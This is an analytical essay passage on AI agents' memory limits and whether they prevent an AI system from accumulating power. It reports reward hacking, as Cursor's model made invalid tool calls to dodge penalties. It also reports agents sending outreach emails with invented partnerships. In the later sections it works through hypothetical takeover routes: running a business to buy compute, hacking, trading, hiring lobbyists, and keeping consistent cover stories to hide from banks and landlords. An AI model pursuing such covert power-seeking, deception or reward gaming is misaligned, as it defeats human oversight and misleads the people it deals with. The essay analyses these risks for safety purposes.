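Lin writes that the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision, so Cursor deliberately discarded context. New agents could still make progress from the code alone. Fortune (2026) adds that Cursor credits both the coordinating software and newer models, which stay coherent for longer. There is less evidence about the quality of the work. The migration passed Cursor's automated checks but still needed careful review. A browser with a million lines of code can still display many pages wrongly, and Lin gives no test results for this one.

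The best evidence of practical use comes from the port of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust. At one stage, 64 agents worked on four copies of the code. They finished the first translation in about two days, with two critical reviews of each change, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of it compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took about another 12 hours.

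Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, each checking one detail of the program's behavior. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their workflows when he found problems (quoted in Willison, 2026). By July, the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the Rust version's file names in the installed program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) states that Anthropic owns Bun and that Sumner works there. Few engineers would have had his early access to the model or known the program as well as he did.

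Translating code also requires little memory from each agent. The old code specifies what the new code should do, so an agent working on one file mostly needs that file and the project's conventions. Writing a compiler from scratch was a harder test of memory because the agents had to make design decisions that later sessions would depend on.

### Does the written record explain the difference?

Software projects may have gone better partly because the code itself records most of the work, as it did with Anthropic's harness. Tests also expose mistakes. If an agent breaks the sales tax calculation on a shop's website, a test fails, and the next agent can compare the new formula with the old one in the version history.

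Suppose an agent negotiates with a supplier, who hints that he could lower the price after the holidays if the shop keeps quiet about it. If the agent doesn't write this down, no file will contain it. If it writes "supplier agreed to lower price", the note is wrong, and the mistake won't show until the next invoice arrives.

The closest to a direct comparison comes from the Village, where agents with the same notes, working on the same project, built a working benefits website and sent outreach emails full of invented partnerships. It is easy to notice when a web page doesn't load, but an email with a false claim sends normally. Project Vend's second phase also fits the explanation, since the shop did better once its purchase costs and orders were on record. So does the work on the Linux kernel, which stalled until the tests could show which files were at fault.

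But the software projects had other advantages. Most used newer models than the shop and the 2025 Village did. They also concentrated more computing on one goal. The compiler cost nearly $20,000 in two weeks, while the whole Village, with more than 15 agents, cost around $10,000 a month in mid-2026. Anthropic's employees tried to trick the shopkeeper, a problem the compiler agents didn't have. AI developers also train models heavily on programming. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 still had trouble with their notes in 2026.

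Tests preserve information, but they also help an agent decide what to work on next and when to stop. Kozobarich describes agents that planned a scavenger hunt for people and within five minutes had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events in 24 time zones. The agents hadn't forgotten anything, but they had no measure of success to help them see that the plan was getting worse. The cases don't show how much of software's advantage comes from its record of past work and how much from its clear goals.

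The gap between software and open-ended work is probably smaller than these cases make it look, because the software projects are selected while the record of open-ended ones is nearly complete. Cursor and Anthropic sell coding tools and would have little reason to write about agents that produced an unusable program after three weeks. AI Digest runs the Village in public and publishes its transcripts, including the embarrassing parts. Carlini is more forthcoming than most, since he reports that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and lists the repairs that failed. Even so, his project is one example of what a team of agents can do with a good test suite, so it doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

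### What METR's time horizon measures

Discussions of long AI projects often cite the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

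chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any b. With b = 1 and a horizon of 320 minutes, for example, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes and about 12% of those that take a 40-hour week.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Published by METR |
|---|---|---|
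| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The first two figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. It did not consider its June 2026 figures robust either, so the measure is no longer a very reliable way to rank the strongest models.

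The horizon counts the hours a person would need for a task, not the hours the model runs, so it doesn't measure memory across sessions. A model may finish a person's day of work much faster and within one context. Most of the tasks are also far shorter than a day, and each gives the model everything it needs in the instructions and files at the start. A model never has to return to a task after a week and recall the reasons for its earlier decisions or find out what a colleague has changed.

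A horizon of several hours therefore doesn't limit a model to projects of that length, or guarantee that it will complete them. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, was the first model to build a C compiler for Carlini that passed large test suites, a project that would take a skilled programmer far longer than five hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, yet in the AI Village it spent weeks on spreadsheets instead of its assigned goals.

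## Do these memory limits stop an AI system from accumulating power?

The memory limits of 2025 made it very hard for an AI system to accumulate power on its own. Accumulating power means gaining money, access, influence or capability and using it to gain more, as a company does when it spends its profits on expansion. The limits are a much weaker reason to think that later systems will be unable to do this, because agents can already get around many of these limits by keeping good records.

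The argument that memory is a barrier has three premises:

1. Accumulating power takes projects of weeks or months.
2. Such projects require an agent to keep track of where things stand and to learn from events.
3. The models of 2025 did neither reliably.

If the reported memory limits are real, the AI systems of 2025 couldn't have accumulated much power on their own. To conclude that AI systems can't do so at all, one would also have to assume that the limits will last.

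The claim about 2025 models is largely right. Agents in MemoryArena completed at most a fifth of the tasks that spanned several sessions, agents in the AI Village acted on false notes for days, and people had to stop bad deals at the office shop. However, poor judgement caused some of these failures, and agents did much better on software projects.

### Does gaining power take weeks?

An AI system could gain some things quickly, such as a list of passwords, which takes minutes to copy and fits easily in one context. But the owner may notice and change the passwords, so the theft leads to lasting power only if the system soon uses them to get something harder to take back. That usually means dealing with people and institutions that work slowly. A bank may take days to open an account, clients often pay after a month, and elections are years apart.

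Much of this time is waiting, which uses almost no tokens. At the pace assumed earlier, an agent that works on a project for half an hour a week produces about 780,000 tokens in three months, which fits in a single million-token window. The memory an agent needs depends more on how much it has to read and do than on how long the project lasts.

People can also provide the continuity. Someone who uses AI to gain power can keep track of the plan themselves and give the model a series of short tasks. Or a company might put an AI system in charge of its purchasing and widen its authority every few months because it does the job well. The system would gain influence without carrying out a long project. The argument that memory limits are a barrier applies only to systems that have to run the whole project themselves.

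### A three-week project

Suppose an agent starts a translation business to pay for more computing power and works on it for 15 working days. Assume it reads or writes 2 million new tokens a day. At the earlier pace, that is about 1,000 steps, or 17 hours of running time. An agent that reads long contracts would use more tokens, and one that mostly waits for replies would use far fewer.

The project then produces 30 million tokens. That fills 150 windows of 200,000 tokens, with 149 handoffs between them, or 30 windows of 1 million, with 29 handoffs.

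On the first day, the agent promises its largest client that it won't work for the client's main rival. Two weeks later, the rival offers it a contract. If the agent carries information forward only in summaries, and each summary has a 0.99 probability of retaining the promise, the promise has a 22% chance of surviving 149 handoffs and a 75% chance of surviving 29. The table applies the same assumptions to shorter and longer projects.

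| Length of project | New tokens | Promise survives, 200,000-token windows | Promise survives, 1-million-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 10 million | 61% | 91% |
| 15 working days | 30 million | 22% | 75% |
| 65 working days | 130 million | 0.1% | 27% |

The number of handoffs no longer matters if the agent writes its promises in a file and the harness makes it reread the file at the start of every session. If the agent records each promise with probability 0.99 and nobody edits the file afterwards, each promise has a 99% chance of being in its context in any later session. If the agent made 40 promises on the first day, after 149 handoffs it would still have about nine of them using summaries alone, or 39 or 40 using the file. A list of 40 promises takes up perhaps 1,500 tokens.

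The agent could still overlook a line in its context. If that happens 5% of the time, it keeps the promise in about 94% of cases (0.99 × 0.95). Many businesses would accept that rate.

So an agent can keep track of where things stand mostly by keeping good records, provided it recognizes what it will need and records it correctly. But it may not realize that a friendly remark to a client amounted to a promise, and Village agents recorded guesses as facts when they rewrote their notes. Learning from events is harder, because notes can hold only what the agent can put into words.

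### What notes leave out

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in a June essay that notes can't replace learning. He had spent more than 100 hours building small tools with language models, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. The models did these tasks moderately well but didn't get better at them. His human editors improved because they noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked.

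Patel compares the use of notes to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read, and none of them ever learns. He also describes writing an essay with a model. The first few paragraphs it suggested were bad, but after he rewrote them its suggestions improved. That improvement was lost when the session ended. Claude Code would even undo an optimization it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

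A better note would help more in some of these examples than in others. One more sentence in the summary would have saved the optimization, but Patel's taste in clips is much harder to write down. In the translation business, how to tell from a first email that a client will pay late is harder to record in a file than the fact that one client pays 40 days late. A person may learn to tell after working with 200 clients, without being able to explain how.

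But the saxophone comparison makes notes look less useful than they are, because Patel's students each start as beginners, while a model starts every session with everything it learned in training. The model is more like a trained saxophonist who joins a different band every night and reads a page about how that band plays. He would get through the concert, but he wouldn't play like someone who had been with the band for years.

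Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to put a number on this gap. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score covers ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The score for this ability has three parts:

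| Part | Example of a question or request | Weight | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking pieces of information | What was the name of the person you met yesterday? | 4% | 0% |
| Remembering meaning | What was the main conflict in the film from last weekend? | 3% | 0% |
| Remembering exactly | What is on our grocery list? | 3% | 0% |

In October 2025, ChatGPT could already carry some facts from one chat to the next, and a saved memory might well have held the grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such retrieval and very long contexts as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. In their view, long contexts take a lot of computation, overload attention and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

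The score of zero for storing new memories doesn't settle whether a system could run a long project. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-like abilities and doesn't directly predict automation. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Under those weights, such a system could still score 90% overall. A person who can't form new memories would also score zero on this part, but might still keep a business going with a diary and a good filing system.

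### Firms and states forget too

An AI system might gain power over many sessions without recalling earlier ones, much as organizations do while their members change. A tax office can pursue a case for ten years, even after the officials who worked on it have left, because each new official reads the file and continues. Firms keep contracts, accounts and minutes for the same reason. Many firms and states have lasted far longer than any of their members, and some have become very powerful.

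However, organizations also rely on experienced staff, who teach newcomers what the files leave out, and they rarely replace everyone at once. In the three-week project, an agent with a 200,000-token window would replace the window's entire contents about ten times a day. This is like a firm replacing its whole staff ten times a day, which no firm has had to do.

An AI system has advantages that partly make up for its memory limits. Each new session is exactly as skilled as the last, and it can read hundreds of pages of records at once. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Patel (2026) said that an AI system could read all of a company's internal messages in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Patel took this as evidence that records are not enough. He argued that if AI workers are so easy to bring into a company, but employers still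 pay people more than $50 trillion a year, the models probably lack something important. Amodei replied that companies take time to adopt any technology because of legal reviews, security checks and the need to persuade managers. Both explanations could be true, and the wage figure is consistent with either.

Copies can also divide the work. If ten agents share the 30 million tokens equally, each fills 15 windows of 200,000 tokens, and a promise has to survive only 14 handoffs, which it does 87% of the time. The agents would have to keep each other informed, since the one that made the promise may not be the one that hears from the rival. OpenAI agents coordinated in writing in July 2026, using a shared message board during a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

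Some work can grow far beyond any context window in this way. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even at one token per line, the longer version would fill a million-token window more than 17 times. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to remember why an early step is correct, but there is no such check for other kinds of work, such as keeping a promise to a client.

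### Six months in a context window

Amodei thinks AI systems may not need to learn on the job in the way Patel describes. In the interview, he said learning within a context is similar to human learning at work, though weaker and shorter-lived, and noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought in-context learning and the broad skills models gain in training might together be enough for AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center". He added that most of AI's effects on national security could also happen without continual learning.

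Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code itself stores what earlier work has produced. Amodei replied that if a model can read the code and then do what takes a new employee six months to learn, reading has replaced those six months of learning. This is a good reply where the relevant knowledge is written down, but it doesn't help with Patel's video editors, whose knowledge of his taste is mostly unwritten.

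Longer context windows would let a model keep more of its raw experience instead of a summary. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei described lengthening them as an "engineering and inference problem" that mainly involves training models on longer texts and finding the hardware to serve them. He suggested that accuracy suffers when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. GPT-6 Astra's high scores near a million tokens fit this explanation, but windows still hadn't grown by November 2026.

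Today's largest common context windows hold a million tokens. They would have to grow about 260-fold to hold six months of an agent's work, which comes to about 260 million tokens at 2 million per working day. The agent could also discard most of the record, but to fit six months into a million tokens, it would have to choose correctly which 0.4% to keep.

In a follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel draws a further conclusion from Amodei's remark about training on short contexts. He reasons that if skill with short texts doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, skill at many short office tasks may not carry over to building a business from nothing. He calls this an open question and admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

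### Learning by changing the weights

The most direct remedy would be letting a model's weights change as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that large language models still have the problem. A language model stores everything in the same weights, whereas the human brain has one part that stores new memories quickly and another that changes slowly.

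*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss by training the small model Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, the researchers asked the model new questions about the 19 earlier ones, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

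| Training method for each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Imitating prewritten answers from a copy that could see the fact | 13% |
| Writing its own answers, with corrections from such a copy | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and questions with answers | 46% |

The original model got 91% right when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though the grading was more lenient. So for a fact that fits on one line, a note was much more reliable than the best of these ways of changing the weights.

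The forgetting wasn't complete. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69% of the increase in likelihood that training had given the statement of that fact. Retention depended mainly on how the researchers trained the later facts. After ten more facts, the model still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact if the later training used varied examples, and 8% to 9% if it used repeated statements. Better training methods may therefore prevent much of the loss.

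Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found one such method. A model has a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, which it uses to score how likely that token is to come next. In their experiments, much of the forgetting came from changes to the rows for tokens that were rare in the new training text. A one-line change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights. Correcting the rows after training recovered less than 5%. These models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and the method addresses training on large bodies of text, such as text in a new language, rather than on a single event.

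Some companies already retrain models on data from their use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users of its programming model, uses their reactions as a training signal and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to cheat by making invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail, because the software ignored attempts that contained them. According to Inc. Russia, a start-up called Trajectory sells continual retraining for open models to customers including Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey.

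Cursor's method produces lasting improvement from experience, but it combines weak signals from a very large number of sessions, and most of the feedback arrives within an hour. A business lesson often comes from a single event, such as a client failing to pay, and its meaning may become clear only months later.

An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would also have trouble using these methods. It would need a copy of its own weights and enough computing power to train them, and getting those would already be a large gain in power. It would need neither to write notes to a text file. Someone running an open model on their own computers could retrain it, but then a person would have provided the weights and computing power.

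Google's prototype Hope has components that change at different speeds, so that new information interferes less with old. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM's Gabe Goodhart says Google's results don't solve forgetting. He adds that there is a commercial reason to keep weights fixed, because customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, and a model that keeps learning might behave differently for each of them.

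Continual learning could also undo safety training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Continual Learning in Transition* that training a model on one new task after another weakens its safety behaviour as well as its general ability. They also report that researchers increasingly count improvements outside the weights as continual learning, including memory files and collections of reusable skills that agents write for themselves. By that definition, some agents in 2025 already had a primitive form of continual learning.

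### Could not or cannot

Predictions that developers would soon solve continual learning have so far been too optimistic. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted they would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of success within a year or two. In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers what could still prevent superintelligent AI by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Beren Millidge of the AI developer Zyphra answered, in part, that developers might fail to solve continual learning.

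But those who consider the problem most serious don't think it is permanent. In 2025, Patel put even odds on AI learning a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, and he found it plausible that superintelligence would arrive by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, replied below the essay that he put even odds on that kind of learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research by then. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the world is too complicated for any fixed body of knowledge, so an agent has to keep learning. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

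These forecasts could all be wrong, but none of these people gives a reason why an AI system could never maintain and learn from a long record, and the small experiments on weights show partial progress. It is reasonable to conclude from the evidence that systems working alone on open-ended projects could not do this in 2025, but not that they never could.

If AI systems overcome these memory limits, the change could happen quickly. Patel points out that a model that learns on the job could combine what all its copies learn, so one system would in effect practise every profession at once. He expects flawed early versions first, which would give people some warning.

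### Routes that depend on experience

Memory matters much more for some ways of gaining power than for others. In his follow-up essay, Patel argues that to train a skill, developers need results that someone can check and a model that can make thousands of attempts from an identical starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a broken program to repair, but nobody can rerun the 1948 Texas Senate race, which launched Lyndon Johnson's rise to national power, to see which of his decisions won it. Patel says that court cases, trading and building a business also depend on scarce real-world experience.

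The table sorts some routes by how much an agent could leave to written records. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Route | What the records hold | What is hard to write down | How much opponents adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small paid jobs online | Orders, finished work, payments | Little | Little |
| Breaking into computer systems | Code, logs, results of attempts | Little | A lot, once defenders notice |
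| AI research | Code, data, results | Which ideas are worth pursuing | Little |
| Trading | Prices, orders, profits | Why a strategy worked | Constantly |
| Building a large company | Accounts, contracts, messages | Whom to trust, what customers will want | A lot |
| Gaining political influence | Votes, speeches, donations | Private loyalties and grudges | Constantly |

The routes near the top divide fairly well into short tasks with checkable results. An agent translating a document doesn't need to know how other agents translated earlier ones, beyond a list of agreed terms. For routes near the bottom, each decision depends on a history that is partly unwritten. A legislator who promises to support a bill may be sincere, or may have promised the other side to oppose it, and an adviser who has known her for ten years can often tell which.

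Opponents also make old notes less reliable. If defenders have closed a security hole since last week, a note that the method works will mislead the agent in its next session. The agent needs to replace the outdated fact, which memory systems were especially bad at in 2025. A useful note would include when the method last worked, to prompt the agent to test it again in a later session.

An AI system could start with the easier routes to power and use the proceeds to pursue the harder ones. For example, it could use money from translation work to hire a lawyer or lobbyist who has the contacts and experience it lacks. The system would then need much less unwritten knowledge of its own, but it would have to judge whether the person it hired was competent and honest. It would also depend on that person, who might become suspicious.

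### What a perfect memory wouldn't solve

An agent that remembered everything could still fail because of poor judgement. Suppose the translation business depends on 60 important decisions, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.98. Even with perfect memory, it would get all 60 right only 30% of the time. Most businesses survive some mistakes, so this understates the chance of success, but better memory would help only by preventing mistakes caused by forgetting.

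Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Patel's 2025 essay that something other than an inability to learn on the job limits AI systems at most useful tasks. He pointed out that models still did worse at programming than people given three hours for the same task, which is too short for months of experience to matter. Models have since become much better at programming without a solution to continual learning, which supports his view. In the September 2026 discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave two reasons models keep disappointing people after an impressive start: they have weak judgement and can't check their own work.

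People also resist losing power. Banks check their customers' identities, competitors cut prices, courts freeze assets, and a developer that discovers what its system is doing can shut it down. None of this depends on the system's memory. A stronger system might overcome more of this resistance, but it would also give people more reason to organize against it.

Forgetting makes some of this resistance harder to overcome, especially for an agent that has to hide what it is doing. Such an agent might tell a bank that its money comes from consulting, a landlord that it represents a charity, and a client that it has an office in Leeds. A month later, it has to give each of them the same story it gave them before. If the agent forgets and gives the bank a new explanation in a later session, an employee can compare it with the one on file.
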